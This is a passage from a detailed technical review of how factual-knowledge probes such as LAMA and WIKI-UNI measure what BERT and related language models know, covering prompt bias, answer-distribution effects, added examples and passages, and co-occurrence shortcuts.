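The prompt largely decides which answers BERT gives most often, but with hand-written templates, whether an answer is correct depends more on the subject. In a test where all answers were equally common, BERT-large still gave one of its five most frequent answers for a relation 52% of the time. It got 16% of the facts right, which is about half its score on LAMA but ten times the score from always giving the same answer.

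### How a default answer can score well

In some of LAMA's relations, one answer is much more common than the others. Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the continent questions, and French to 60% of the native-language questions. Wiland and colleagues attribute the Antarctic majority to random sampling from Wikidata, which has entries for many small Antarctic islands that few texts mention, such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island.

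A model that has learned no facts can still score well on a relation if most subjects share the same answer. Zhong and colleagues trained an OptiPrompt for a copy of BERT-base with random parameters. It scored 72.3% on continents, and all of its correct answers were "Antarctica". The pretrained BERT-base reached 86.3% with OptiPrompt, but it also placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

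More generally, suppose someone guesses without looking at the subject and gives each answer *o* with probability $q(o)$. If $a(o)$ is the share of facts for which *o* is correct, the expected score is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{P@1}] = \sum_{o} q(o)\, a(o)$$

The score is high when the answers the guesser guesses most often are also common in the test. If all *n* answers are equally common, $a(o)$ is $1/n$ for every answer, so the expected score is $1/n$ whichever answers the guesser guesses most often.

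### The same relations with even answers

Cao and colleagues built such a test, WIKI-UNI, in 2021. It has the same 41 relations as the T-REx part of LAMA. For each relation, they sampled 50,000 Wikidata facts with single-token answers and removed those whose answers weren't in the model's vocabulary. They then deleted answers with fewer facts than the median and cut the others down to the median. If the median city had 20 people, for example, and London had 3,000, they would keep 20 randomly chosen Londoners. The result has about 70,000 facts, twice as many as LAMA.

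BERT-large scored 30.36% on LAMA and 16.47% on WIKI-UNI in the same experiments. The table shows the percentage of each test that the most common answers cover, averaged over relations.

| | Most common answer | Five most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, correct answers | 22.0 | 48.0 |
| LAMA, BERT-large's answers | 31.1 | 57.9 |
| WIKI-UNI, correct answers | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| WIKI-UNI, BERT-large's answers | 27.1 | 52.2 |

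BERT-large repeated a few answers often in both tests, although only LAMA's correct answers are concentrated in this way. On WIKI-UNI, any five answers can be correct for at most 7.8% of the facts in an average relation. BERT-large gave its five most frequent answers 52.2% of the time, so at least 44% of its answers had to be wrong.

BERT-large's most frequent answers were also similar in both tests. Cao and colleagues counted how often it gave each answer and correlated the counts for LAMA with those for WIKI-UNI. The correlation was above 0.8 for more than half of the relations, whether the prompts were hand-written, mined or made by AutoPrompt. RoBERTa-large's score fell from 23.65% on LAMA to 13.59% on WIKI-UNI. Its answers were even more repetitive than BERT-large's, with five answers making up 63.6% of its predictions on WIKI-UNI.

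Cao and colleagues concluded that LAMA scores mainly measure how well a prompt fits the test's answer distribution. But BERT-large's lower score on WIKI-UNI can't all be due to its evenly distributed answers, because the facts changed too. Each LAMA fact has a matching Wikipedia sentence, whereas WIKI-UNI's facts come straight from Wikidata, and some may never have appeared in BERT's training text. Nobody has separated the two effects, for example by balancing the answers using only facts stated in Wikipedia.

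WIKI-UNI's facts are also spread unevenly across its 41 relations. Wiland and colleagues note that seven relations contain more than half of the facts. This would distort a pooled score, but it doesn't distort scores that give every relation equal weight.

The 16.47% is also evidence that the prompt doesn't decide everything. A guesser who ignored the subject would score at most 1.7% on average, so BERT-large must have used the subject to get most of its correct answers. Averaging LAMA scores over distinct answers instead of facts also supports this, since the majority baseline falls to 2.2% while BERT-base still scores 22.8%. Neither result shows that the models recall facts about specific entities, because both tests include questions like who makes the Fiat Multipla, which can be answered from the name alone.

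### Masking the subject

Cao and colleagues measured the prompt's influence more directly with prompt-only prediction, which hides the subject as well as the object. The probabilities at the object's position then show which answers the model predicts from the template alone.

Cao and colleagues compared the prompt-only probabilities with how often BERT-large gave each answer on WIKI-UNI when it saw the subjects. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations for all three kinds of prompts. In the other relations, the subject had more effect, mainly because it indicated the type of answer.

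These correlations compare overall frequencies, so they can't show what decided any particular answer. For example, a test might have 50 cities and two people born in each. Say a model has learned the birthplace of one person per city and answers "London" for everyone else. When the subject is masked, it gives London a probability of 60% and divides the rest equally among the other cities. The correlation would be 1, even though the model had recalled half of the facts. We would expect a high correlation both from a model that guesses every answer and from one that falls back on a default only when it hasn't learned the fact.

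Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, measured the score from always giving a template's default answer, the one BERT-base ranks highest when the subject is masked. They let BERT-base choose only among answers of the right type, such as cities for birthplaces, which raises its scores. In LAMA's template for religion, the default was "Christian", with a probability of about 90%. But always giving the default would score just 5.2% on LAMA, compared with 37.1% for BERT-base when it saw the subjects.

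So the most likely default explains few of the correct answers that BERT-base gives with LAMA's own templates. The prompt could still contribute more than 5.2 points. It may narrow the choice to a few common answers, such as French, Italian and English, and the model may then pick one that suits the person's name. Cao and colleagues' "guided guessing" describes this kind of mixture, which a baseline that always gives the same answer can't measure.

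### Do better prompts just fit the test better?

Cao and colleagues also suspected that mined and searched prompts do better on LAMA because their default answers happen to be the common ones. They tested this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{o} P(o) \log \frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}$$

The divergence is zero when *P* and *Q* are identical and becomes large when *P* gives a high probability to answers that are very rare under *Q*. Cao and colleagues calculated it between the prompt-only probabilities and the distribution of LAMA's correct answers. The hand-written templates had a divergence of 12.27 and a score of 30.36%, the mined ones 10.40 and 39.49%, and AutoPrompt's 10.27 and 40.36%. Prompts with a smaller divergence scored higher, though these are only three averages.

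They also gave examples of single relations:

| Relation | Template | P@1 in percent | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | [X] is [Y] citizen | 0.00 | 24.67 |
| Citizenship | [X] returned to [Y] | 43.58 | 6.32 |
| Work location | [X] used to work in [Y] | 11.01 | 19.07 |
| Work location | [X] was born in [Y] | 40.25 | 2.21 |
| Instance of | [X] is a [Y] | 30.15 | 22.98 |
| Instance of | [X] is a small [Y] | 52.60 | 13.98 |

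The work-location example is good evidence for their view. "Was born in" asks for a different fact, yet it nearly quadrupled the score.

The citizenship example is weaker, because LAMA's template for it calls for the wrong type of word. Almost any sentence that ends with a country, including the accurate "[X] is a citizen of [Y]", would have a lower divergence and a higher score, so the improvement doesn't require a misleading template. The divergence depends both on whether a prompt produces the right type of word and on whether it favours the most common words of that type, but only the second exploits LAMA's uneven distribution of answers.

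Xu and colleagues separate the two better because they restricted answers to the right type and tested the same prompts on both LAMA and WIKI-UNI. Replacing LAMA's templates with OptiPrompt raised BERT-base's score by 12.6 points on LAMA but only 3.1 on WIKI-UNI. For AutoPrompt, the gains were 6.8 and 0.6 points. Always giving the top prompt-only answer would score 13.5% on LAMA with AutoPrompt and 16.5% with OptiPrompt, about three times the score with the hand-written templates. Most of the optimised prompts' advantage therefore seems to depend on LAMA's uneven distribution of answers, as Cao and colleagues suspected, although OptiPrompt keeps a small lead when answers are evenly distributed.

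### Adding solved examples

A prompt can also include examples, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" before "Steve Jobs was born in [MASK]". Cao and colleagues put ten random examples from the same relation before each LAMA prompt, none of which had the correct answer as its object. BERT-large's score rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. The examples corrected 11.8% of the answers but turned 5.9% from right to wrong.

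To find out why, Cao and colleagues assigned each relation an answer type, the narrowest Wikidata category that covers over 80% of its objects, such as "city" for birthplaces. Most of the improvement came from getting the type right. On citizenship, the score rose by 43 points, and the share of answers that were countries rose by 84 points. Every answer that changed from wrong to right also changed type.

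The examples hardly helped BERT-large choose between answers of the same type. Among candidates of the right type, the correct one moved up for 33% of facts, stayed in place for 35% and moved down for 31%. However, excluding the correct answer from the examples may have made them look less useful than they are. Including ten cities in the examples, for instance, probably makes BERT-large more likely to repeat one of those cities, all of which are wrong.

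Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, argued instead that examples help because a cloze prompt is often ambiguous, and examples clarify what kind of answer is wanted. Rodmarton is an English village, but given "Rodmarton is a [MASK]", BERT-large's top answer was "farmer", with a probability of 3.9%. With an example about an airport placed before the prompt, the top answers were "town" and "village". With "Nantmor is a village" placed before it, "village" had a probability of 75.5%.

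They chose examples whose subjects had BERT-base vectors similar to that of the question's subject. Ten such examples raised BERT-large's score on T-REx from 32.5% to 44.8%, which they took as a sign that language models contain more knowledge than researchers had assumed. But the examples could contain the correct answer, as in the Rodmarton case, and similar subjects often share an answer, so some of the increase may come from copying. The airport example is better evidence that BERT-large had some information about Rodmarton, since it contained neither "town" nor "village", but that information could have come from the English-sounding name.

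Examples help least when the prompt is already clear. In Adolphs and colleagues' tests, ten similar examples lowered BERT-large's score on the two capital relations from 74.5% to 68.7%, and on Google-RE from 10.5% to 7.0%. They suspect that BERT-large gets many places of birth and death right by guessing from names, and that the examples disrupt these guesses. Scores can fall much further in other models. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, random examples lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on manufacturers by 50 points and on "capital of" by 39.

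### Adding a passage

Giving BERT-large a paragraph from a search engine raises its score by more than Cao and colleagues' examples did. Petroni and colleagues (2020) found that on T-REx, the paragraph changed 17.2% of answers from wrong to right, including 14.0% where the paragraph contained the answer. It changed 6.3% from right to wrong.

Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment and split the facts by whether the paragraph contained the answer. They then masked the answer in the paragraph to see if the rest of the text was enough. The table gives BERT-large's P@1 in percent.

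| Facts | Prompt only | With paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30.4 | 41.4 |
| Answer in the paragraph | 34.8 | 64.1 |
| Answer not in the paragraph | 25.4 | 23.3 |
| All, with the answer masked in the paragraph | 30.4 | 35.7 |

BERT-large kept about half of its improvement when Cao and colleagues masked the answer in the added paragraph. Most of the improvement that remained came from paragraphs in which BERT-large could restore the masked word. Its score rose from 39.6% to 60.8% with these paragraphs, and from 28.8% to 35.8% with the others. Cao and colleagues call this implicit leakage, because the rest of the paragraph gives the answer away. It could also be recall, since a paragraph about someone's life may help BERT-large retrieve a fact when a five-word prompt doesn't. RoBERTa-large lost almost all of its improvement when they masked the answer, falling from 31.4% to 24.4%, close to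 the 23.7% it scored without a paragraph.

Petroni and colleagues also tried irrelevant or unreliable passages. They had a next-word model with 1.4 billion parameters write five sentences in response to each question. Adding these sentences corrected 7.0% of BERT-large's answers on T-REx but made 8.2% wrong. Other passages were about a different subject with a different answer, such as another person's birthplace. Across all three sources, these passages lowered BERT-large's score by 0.5 points when a separator divided the passage from the prompt, but by 12.4 points when both formed a single segment.

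Petroni and colleagues attribute this robustness to BERT's second training task, judging whether one piece of text originally followed another. BERT-large classified only 14% of the mismatched T-REx pairs as continuous text, compared with 90% of the pairs with search results. RoBERTa, which wasn't trained on this task, was more easily misled.

These results show that the prompt's influence is limited. BERT-large usually answered correctly when given the matching passage, even though the template was the same with and without it. BERT seems to give a template's default answers mainly when it has little other evidence about the subject.

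### Subtracting the default

If the prompt pushes BERT towards certain answers, a tester can try to measure the push and remove it. Xu and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once with the subject and once with the subject masked. They took the vector at the answer's position from the last layer before the output layer and subtracted the second vector from the first:

$$\tilde{V} = V_{t_r(s)} - V_{t_r(\text{[MASK]})}$$

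The output layer then converted the difference into scores for the candidates. Because that layer is linear, the effect is roughly to rank each candidate *o* by how much the subject raises its probability:

$$\text{score}(o) \approx \log \frac{P(o \mid t_r(s))}{P(o \mid t_r(\text{[MASK]}))}$$

Suppose that naming the Albanians lowers the probability of "Christian" from 90% to 80% and raises that of "Muslim" from 2% to 10%. "Christian" is still far more probable, but "Muslim" now ranks first by relative increase because its probability rose fivefold. Xu and colleagues report that BERT-base's answer changed in this way from "Christian" to "Muslim" for the Albanians, from "Intel" to "Apple" for the developer of iChat, and from "forward" to "goaltender" for the position of the ice hockey player Tuukka Rask.

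The table shows BERT-base's P@1 in percent before and after the subtraction.

| Prompts | WIKI-UNI before | WIKI-UNI after | LAMA before | LAMA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's manual templates | 20.0 | 24.2 | 37.1 | 32.4 |
| LPAQA | 19.7 | 24.3 | 38.1 | 31.0 |
| AutoPrompt | 20.6 | 24.7 | 43.9 | 33.4 |
| OptiPrompt | 23.1 | 25.7 | 49.7 | 34.1 |

The improvement on WIKI-UNI suggests that default answers sometimes hide information BERT-base has about a subject. This information may still be only an association with the subject's name. For instance, the "i" in "iChat" would be enough to suggest Apple.

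The drop on LAMA is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the removal of an undeserved advantage. They found that with AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, the prompt had favoured the correct answer in up to 90% of the newly wrong cases. But subtraction also penalises BERT-base for facts it did recall if their answers are defaults. If BERT-base recalls that Jean Marais spoke French, it should get credit even though most people in the test also spoke French. The corrected 32.4% is therefore not a cleaner measure of stored facts than the original 37.1%.

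Xu and colleagues tried to settle this by deleting the facts whose correct answers were among the prompt's top defaults. After they deleted the facts matching the top 32 defaults, subtraction raised BERT-base's LAMA score with LPAQA's prompts by 10.8 points. However, the deletion meant that those 32 answers were always wrong, so a method that discourages them was almost certain to help.

The same correction had similar effects on Llama 2 7B. With LAMA's templates, its score rose from 27.5% to 31.9% on WIKI-UNI and fell from 51.9% to 48.4% on LAMA.

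Youssef and colleagues describe several other corrections in their survey. One estimates a model's preference for common and recent words from neutral inputs and adjusts the output probabilities, which makes scores vary less between prompts. Another trains prompts to make all possible answers equally likely when there is no subject. A third compares the correct answer's probability under the right relation with its probability under a wrong one, so that an answer doesn't score well merely because it is associated with the subject.

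### Averaging over prompts and names

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, took another approach. They drew a causal diagram of how a probe produces a score and identified three influences that can distort comparisons between models:

- A model may do better with a prompt because the wording resembles its training text.
- It may respond differently to different names for the same thing. BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America".
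- Its training text may overlap more with the source of the test.

They demonstrated the third influence by training BERT and GPT-2 further on 99,000 sentences. Training on the Wikipedia sentences that accompany LAMA's facts shrank BERT-large's lead over GPT-2 medium from 16.5 points to 9.4. Training instead on the type of web text GPT-2 was trained on lowered BERT-base's score from 37.1% to 30.5%. So part of BERT's advantage on LAMA comes from its training on Wikipedia.

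Their remedy was to average a model's performance over many prompts *p* and ways of writing the fact *x*:

$$P(E \mid do(M=m), R=r) = \sum_{p}\sum_{x} P(p,x)\, P(E \mid m, r, p, x)$$

Here *E* is the performance, *m* the model and *r* the relation. The term $do(M=m)$ means choosing the model by intervention, so that its links with the prompts and test data don't affect the comparison. Nobody knows how often people use each wording, so Cao and colleagues sampled prompts and names and treated them all as equally likely.

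One study ranked eight models on 1,000 random sets of 20 relations and checked how often the most common ranking appeared. With one randomly chosen prompt per relation and one random name per subject, that ranking appeared in 5.5% of runs. With averaging, it appeared in 68.5%.

Averaging makes the ranking more stable, but a model can still score well by guessing. If most templates for native language favour "French", their average will too. The method also keeps LAMA's facts, so models trained on Wikipedia probably retain their advantage.

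A simpler solution is to balance the answers when building the test, as WIKI-UNI does. BEAR also balances them and favors better-known subjects, which reduces the risk that a low score only reflects obscure facts.

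## Do correct answers come from words that often occur together?

Some correct answers probably do come from words that often occur together, especially answers about manufacturers, continents and capitals. By one estimate, an object is about 19 percentage points more likely to be BERT-base's answer if it shares more sentences with the subject than any other object does. A much simpler method, which matches subjects to objects without any information about the relation, scores as high as BERT on LAMA when both choose from a list of possible answers. But BERT does make some use of the relation, since the prompt usually leads it to give the right type of answer.

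### Three different counts

A fact can be frequent in the training text in at least three senses. The text may often mention the object, mention the object alongside the subject, or state the fact itself. The table gives invented counts for an invented composer, Marta Holm, who was born in Graz and worked in Vienna.

| City | Sentences naming the city | Sentences naming the city and Holm | Sentences saying Holm was born there |
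|---|---|---|---|
| London | 50,000 | 4 | 0 |
| Vienna | 20,000 | 60 | 0 |
| Graz | 2,000 | 12 | 5 |

For "Marta Holm was born in [MASK]", where the correct answer is Graz, a model that favours common words would answer London, and one that favours the city most often mentioned with Holm would answer Vienna. Only a model that had learned Holm's birthplace would answer Graz other than by chance. LAMA's majority baseline instead counts how often each object is the correct answer in the test.

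Co-occurrence can also be measured relative to how common the object is. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) does this:

$$\text{PMI}(s,o) = \log \frac{P(o \mid s)}{P(o)}$$

Here $P(o \mid s)$ is the share of sentences about subject *s* that also mention object *o*, and $P(o)$ is the share of all sentences that mention *o*. Holm appears in 0.6% of the sentences about Graz and 0.3% of those about Vienna, so Graz has the highest PMI. A model that chose the city with the highest PMI would get Holm's birthplace right without using the word "born".

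### Why the question is hard to settle

A sentence that states a fact normally names both the subject and the object, so it raises all three counts. BERT learns only from text, so it could hardly have learned a fact without seeing the two names together. T-REx also relies on the two names appearing together to match facts to sentences.

The correct answer also tends to be the word that occurs most often with the subject. In BERT's training text, Paris appears in 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany, according to Elazar and colleagues. If BERT completes "Paris is the capital of [MASK]" with France, the answer may reflect learned information about capitals, or only how often the two names appear together. Accuracy would rise with co-occurrence in either case.

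A better test keeps the subject and changes the relation. The possible explanations then predict different answers about Marta Holm:

- If BERT uses only co-occurrence, it will give the same answer whatever the prompt asks about her.
- If it uses the relation only to find the right type of answer, it will name a language when asked what she spoke, but answer Vienna to every question about a city.
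- If it uses the relation fully, it will answer Graz for her birthplace and Vienna for her place of work.

A model that relied only on how common the object is would answer London for Holm and for everybody else.

### Estimating the effect in masked models

In their 2022 study, Elazar and colleagues estimated how much such statistics affect the answers of 32 masked language models. These were BERT-base, BERT-large, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, four sizes of ALBERT, and a RoBERTa-base that they trained themselves on BERT's text. They tested three shortcuts:

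- **Exact match:** The model repeats the object from a sentence in its training text that is identical to the completed prompt.
- **Pattern and object:** The model gives the object that appears most often with the template's wording, whatever the subject.
- **Subject and object:** The model gives the object that shares the most sentences with the subject, whatever the relation.

To test the last shortcut, they wrote 194 "anti-patterns" for 35 relations. An anti-pattern asks for the same type of answer as the original template but expresses a different relation. For example, one anti-pattern for "[X] was originally aired on [Y]" is "[X] was bought by [Y]".

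For each subject and prompt, they then compared the two objects that shared the most sentences with the subject. In their example, the web browser Safari shares 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. The model answered Apple to "Safari is a product of [MASK]", as the shortcut predicts, but Boeing to "Safari was sold to [MASK]".

The effect is the average difference in how often the model chooses the top object and the runner-up:

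$$\text{effect} = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\big[P(\hat{y}=o \mid o \text{ is top}, c) - P(\hat{y}=o \mid o \text{ is not top}, c)\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, *o* is the object being checked, and *c* is one of five ranges for the number of shared sentences. Comparing objects within a range separates the effect of ranking first from the effect of having a high count. The table gives the estimates in percentage points.

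| Model | Exact match | Pattern and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 copies of BERT-base, average | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.9 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

The subject-object effect was close to zero in models with random parameters. It would be only 0.2 points for a model that always gave the database's answer, so giving correct answers would not produce these results.

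RoBERTa responded more to the template and less to the subject, although it was trained on the same text as BERT. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from an extra task in which BERT and ALBERT learn how sentences relate to each other. They also tested RoBERTa after each pass through the text. The exact-match effect stayed near zero for about 30 passes and then rose to 5.4 points, but memorising more sentences didn't lead to more correct answers, as accuracy on LAMA mostly remained around 22%.

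The averages combine relations with very different results. In the 25 copies of BERT-base, the subject-object effect was 57.7 points for manufacturers, 57.6 for "capital of" and 50.8 for continents, but only 1.9 for birthplaces and almost zero for occupations.

The result for "capital of" weakens what had been the best evidence that BERT stores facts. Co-occurrence might explain much of BERT's success with capitals, because a capital usually appears with its own country more often than with any other. But it can't explain all of it, because Wiland and colleagues got far fewer correct answers from BERT-base with "governmental seat" than with "capital". If BERT only chose the city most closely associated with Uganda, it should have answered Kampala with either wording.

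The anti-patterns also have a problem, because many of them concern things that the training text may never mention, such as who bought a television programme. The model still has to choose one of the relation's objects, so a name associated with the subject is a sensible guess. Elazar and colleagues accept that a good model should guess this way when it hasn't seen a fact, but argue that LAMA's facts were in the training text. That is a good reply for the original templates but not for the anti-patterns. Some anti-patterns also contain "not" or "never", so the model may have used the relation but missed the negation.

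The estimates are correct only if no unmeasured factor affects both the co-occurrence counts and the answers, an assumption that Elazar and colleagues call "strong and untestable".

### Hiding words from the model

In *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) tested which words BERT relies on. They masked the object of a fact in each of about 4.8 million Wikipedia sentences, then masked other words as well and measured how much worse the prediction became.

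One of their sentences gives the dates of Columbus's birth and death and calls him an Italian explorer. The date of his death is the answer to be predicted. They compared the effects of masking four groups of words:

- words that determine the answer according to the database, here "Columbus" and "died"
- words that co-occur strongly with the answer, measured by PMI, here "Columbus" and "explorer"
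- the words nearest to the answer, here "died" and "was"
- randomly chosen words

They masked the same number of words from each group, on average four in a sentence of 23 words. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models restored the missing object.

| Other words masked | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 36.9 | 42.8 |
| Random | 26.7 | 27.1 | 32.7 |
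| Answer-determining | 22.1 | 22.1 | 28.3 |
| Strongly co-occurring | 19.7 | 19.0 | 21.2 |
| Nearest | 2.7 | 2.7 | 9.0 |

Li and colleagues concluded that the models capture facts "ineffectively" because they depend more on nearby and co-occurring words than on the words that determine the answer.

The large effect of nearby words is weak evidence that correct answers come from words that often occur together. Masking the words around the answer leaves a row of blanks and removes most of the clues to grammar and answer type. BERT would probably fail on such a sentence even if it had stored the fact.

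Masking co-occurring words hurts BERT-base slightly more than masking answer-determining words, lowering its score by 16.5 points compared with 14.2. The two groups overlap, with 44% of the answer-determining words also in the co-occurring group. The subject's name, such as "Columbus", often belongs to both. The difference is larger in a version of BERT-large trained with whole words masked, whose score drops by 24.2 points when the co-occurring words are masked and 15.1 when the answer-determining words are.

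Li and colleagues also tested facts with short templates from ParaRel, using a score that combines accuracy and consistency. They included only facts whose object the model had correctly predicted in the full sentence. For BERT-base, this score correlated with dependence on answer-determining words at 0.15, on co-occurring words at 0.00 and on nearby words at −0.22. So BERT did slightly better on the templates when it had used the subject and relation in the full sentence, but a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Some correlation is also expected, because a short template contains little besides the subject and relation.

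### A method that ignores the relation

If BERT uses the relation only to find the right type of answer, a method that is given the type and ignores the relation should do about as well. In *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021) tested such a method using fastText, an older program that learns each word's vector from nearby words and the letters in the word. These vectors are static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence.

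They gave both fastText and BERT-base a list of all the objects that occur in the relation, such as countries. BERT ranked the objects on the list using LAMA's template. The fastText method simply chose the object whose vector was most similar to the subject's:

$$\hat{o} = \underset{o \in C_r}{\arg\max} \; \cos(v_s, v_o)$$

Here $C_r$ is the list for relation *r*, and $v_s$ and $v_o$ are the vectors of the subject and the object. The method uses the relation only to choose the list. If the lists for birthplaces and places of death were the same, it would always give a person the same city for both.

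The table shows P@1 on T-REx in percent. The models chose answers from a list, and answers could have several tokens, so the scores are not comparable with BERT-base's usual 31.1%.

| Method | Vocabulary size | LAMA | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | – | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| BERT-base | 30,000 | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| fastText, BERT's vocabulary | 30,000 | 26.9 | 16.8 |
| fastText | 120,000 | 34.3 | 25.0 |
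| fastText | 500,000 | 39.9 | 31.8 |
| fastText | 1,000,000 | 41.2 | 33.4 |

With a vocabulary of a million entries, fastText beat BERT-base by 1.6 points, and by 2.7 points on the facts whose names don't hint at the answer. Training fastText produced about 0.3% of the carbon emissions of training BERT. Dufter and colleagues suggest that BERT may work in a similar way, narrowing the choice to objects of the right type and then picking the one most similar to the subject.

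A score of about 40% on this version of LAMA is therefore not evidence that a model uses the relation for anything beyond determining the type of answer. But the result doesn't show that BERT and fastText reach their answers in the same way, or even that they get the same facts right.

BERT and fastText give considerably different answers. Relations had 151 possible objects on average, and BERT used 85 of them as answers while fastText used 119. When Dufter and colleagues removed the facts whose answer was the most common one in its relation, BERT's score fell to 35.7% and fastText's rose to 42.5%. BERT therefore benefits more from common answers, and fastText must be better at some of the others.

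They also fed names to BERT without any context, averaged the resulting vectors for each name, and matched them as they had with fastText. This scored much lower than using prompts, whichever layer the vectors came from. BERT's answers therefore seem to depend on how it processes the whole prompt, although averaging may be a poor way to get vectors out of BERT.

Vocabulary size matters because a larger vocabulary gives more names their own vector. With BERT's 30,000 tokens, fastText has to average the vectors of word pieces and scores 12.7 points below BERT, which is much better at combining the pieces of a name. BERT can also infer the type of answer from the template, which is hard to do with static vectors alone.

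### Evidence from next-word models

Kang and Choi (2023) made a more direct comparison in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, but with models that predict the next word. They tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and counted how often names appeared in the same document in the models' training text.

Always choosing the object that appeared with the subject in the most documents gave the right answer for about 60% of the T-REx facts in the test. This matched the accuracy of GPT-J, the largest of the four models. As in the fastText comparison, both this baseline and GPT-J chose only from the relation's own objects, so the options were already the right type of answer.

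In 38% of the cases where GPT-J was wrong, its answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the correct answer did. For example, it gave London as the birthplace of Tim Mitchell, who was born in Detroit. His name appeared with London in 246 documents and with Detroit in 19. It also named Google instead of Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs. Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744.

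Kang and Choi report that in 38% of errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. Raw co-occurrence counts can't explain the other 62%. The share of errors with a more frequent wrong answer rises to 95% when the subject and the correct answer almost never appear together, partly because nearly any plausible wrong answer will then have a higher count.

Further training on LAMA facts didn't remove the link between co-occurrence and accuracy. Kang and Choi also left the facts with the highest co-occurrence out of this training. This helped GPT-J learn the rare facts it was trained on, but not rare facts in the test. Larger models, including GPT-4, showed the same link, although Kang and Choi had to use counts from GPT-J's training text in place of counts from those models' own training text.

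A model may also learn that a subject, an object and a relation word occur together without learning the fact in a usable form. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) tested this in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* by teaching next-word models facts about invented places. One set of texts stated each fact directly, as in "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The other set expressed it indirectly, for example by giving several cities different colours and then saying that the capital of Andoria has the colour given to Copperton. In the indirect texts, several cities appear equally often with Andoria, so co-occurrence can't identify the capital.

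They compared the probability of the correct object after a true statement and after its negation:

$$\text{negation ratio} = \frac{P(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{P(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is not})}$$

A model that relies only on co-occurrence should have a ratio near one. The models trained on direct statements had ratios near one, while those trained on indirect statements had much higher ratios. Llama 3 8B answered simple questions perfectly after either kind of training, but on questions that required combining two facts, it scored 38.8% after training on direct statements and 92.5% after training on indirect ones.

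A cloze prompt resembles the simple questions, so it might not distinguish these two kinds of learning either. But the experiment added only 20 pairs of facts to models that were already trained, and BERT may have learned more from the varied sentences in its original training.

### Tracing and changing the training text

Counting how often a text mentions something is hard because "Buffalo" can mean a city or its football team, and a text may refer to the team only as "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labeled 400 million mentions in Wikipedia using links, a program that identifies names, and another that works out what expressions such as "he" refer to. They trained 12 next-word models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on this text, so they could look up which people, places and things appeared in each model's training data at every step.

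On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, accuracy was more closely related to the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer than to the subject's Wikipedia page views or the mentions of either one alone. This may help explain why Petroni and colleagues found only weak correlations when they counted subjects and objects separately for LAMA. A billion-parameter model got 66% of the questions right when the subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions. Larger models did better mainly on pairs that appeared together in at least 100 passages.

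Factors besides frequency also affected which facts the models learned. They learned some facts that appeared in very few passages and forgot others that appeared in over a thousand. Among the most frequent facts, those the models got right were more often in passages that named both the subject and the answer instead of using pronouns like "he".

Gottesman and colleagues put a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", before the same sentence with its last word missing. The model was less likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the original answer had often appeared together in training.

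LMEnt gives a much better count of shared mentions, but its labels identify names, not the relations between them. A passage that mentions Marta Holm and Graz may say that she was born there or only that she once gave a concert there. The results therefore can't separate the effect of names occurring together from the effect of passages stating the fact.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested for cause and effect by changing the training text. They used two next-word models, the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They picked ParaRel facts that a model first got right at a certain point in training, went back to the previous saved version, and repeated that stretch of training with some documents replaced.

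Replacing the documents that named both a fact's subject and its object lowered accuracy on those facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above the majority baseline. Replacing every document that named either one lowered accuracy to about the baseline, but this affected 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with at most 5% for the first replacement. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case. Moving documents with both names earlier in training made the models learn more of the facts early.

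Shared mentions therefore help these models learn facts, but they are not the only source. The models may have retained something from shared mentions earlier in training, which Nadkarni and colleagues left in place, or combined information from documents that named only the subject or only the object. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, likewise found that removing sentences with both names left some of the information behind, and that removing all mentions of the subject reduced recall further.

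These interventions don't show whether the models learn from sentences that state the fact or just from the two names appearing together, because removing a document removes both. A more informative experiment would delete only the sentences that state the fact and keep the others that contain both names. If a model trained on that text still gave the right answer, the deleted sentences were not necessary for it.

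## Does BERT notice negation and misleading words?

BERT often overlooks negation, and misleading words easily change its answers. When "not" is added to a T-REx prompt, BERT-base still ranks the original answer first about three quarters as often as it does without the "not". When researchers put one well-chosen wrong city in front of each birthplace question, BERT-large still got only two of the 386 answers it had previously got right. It kept a much larger share of its correct answers about capitals. These failures show that BERT's predictions are not judgements about what is true, though it may still have stored facts.

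### Adding "not" to LAMA

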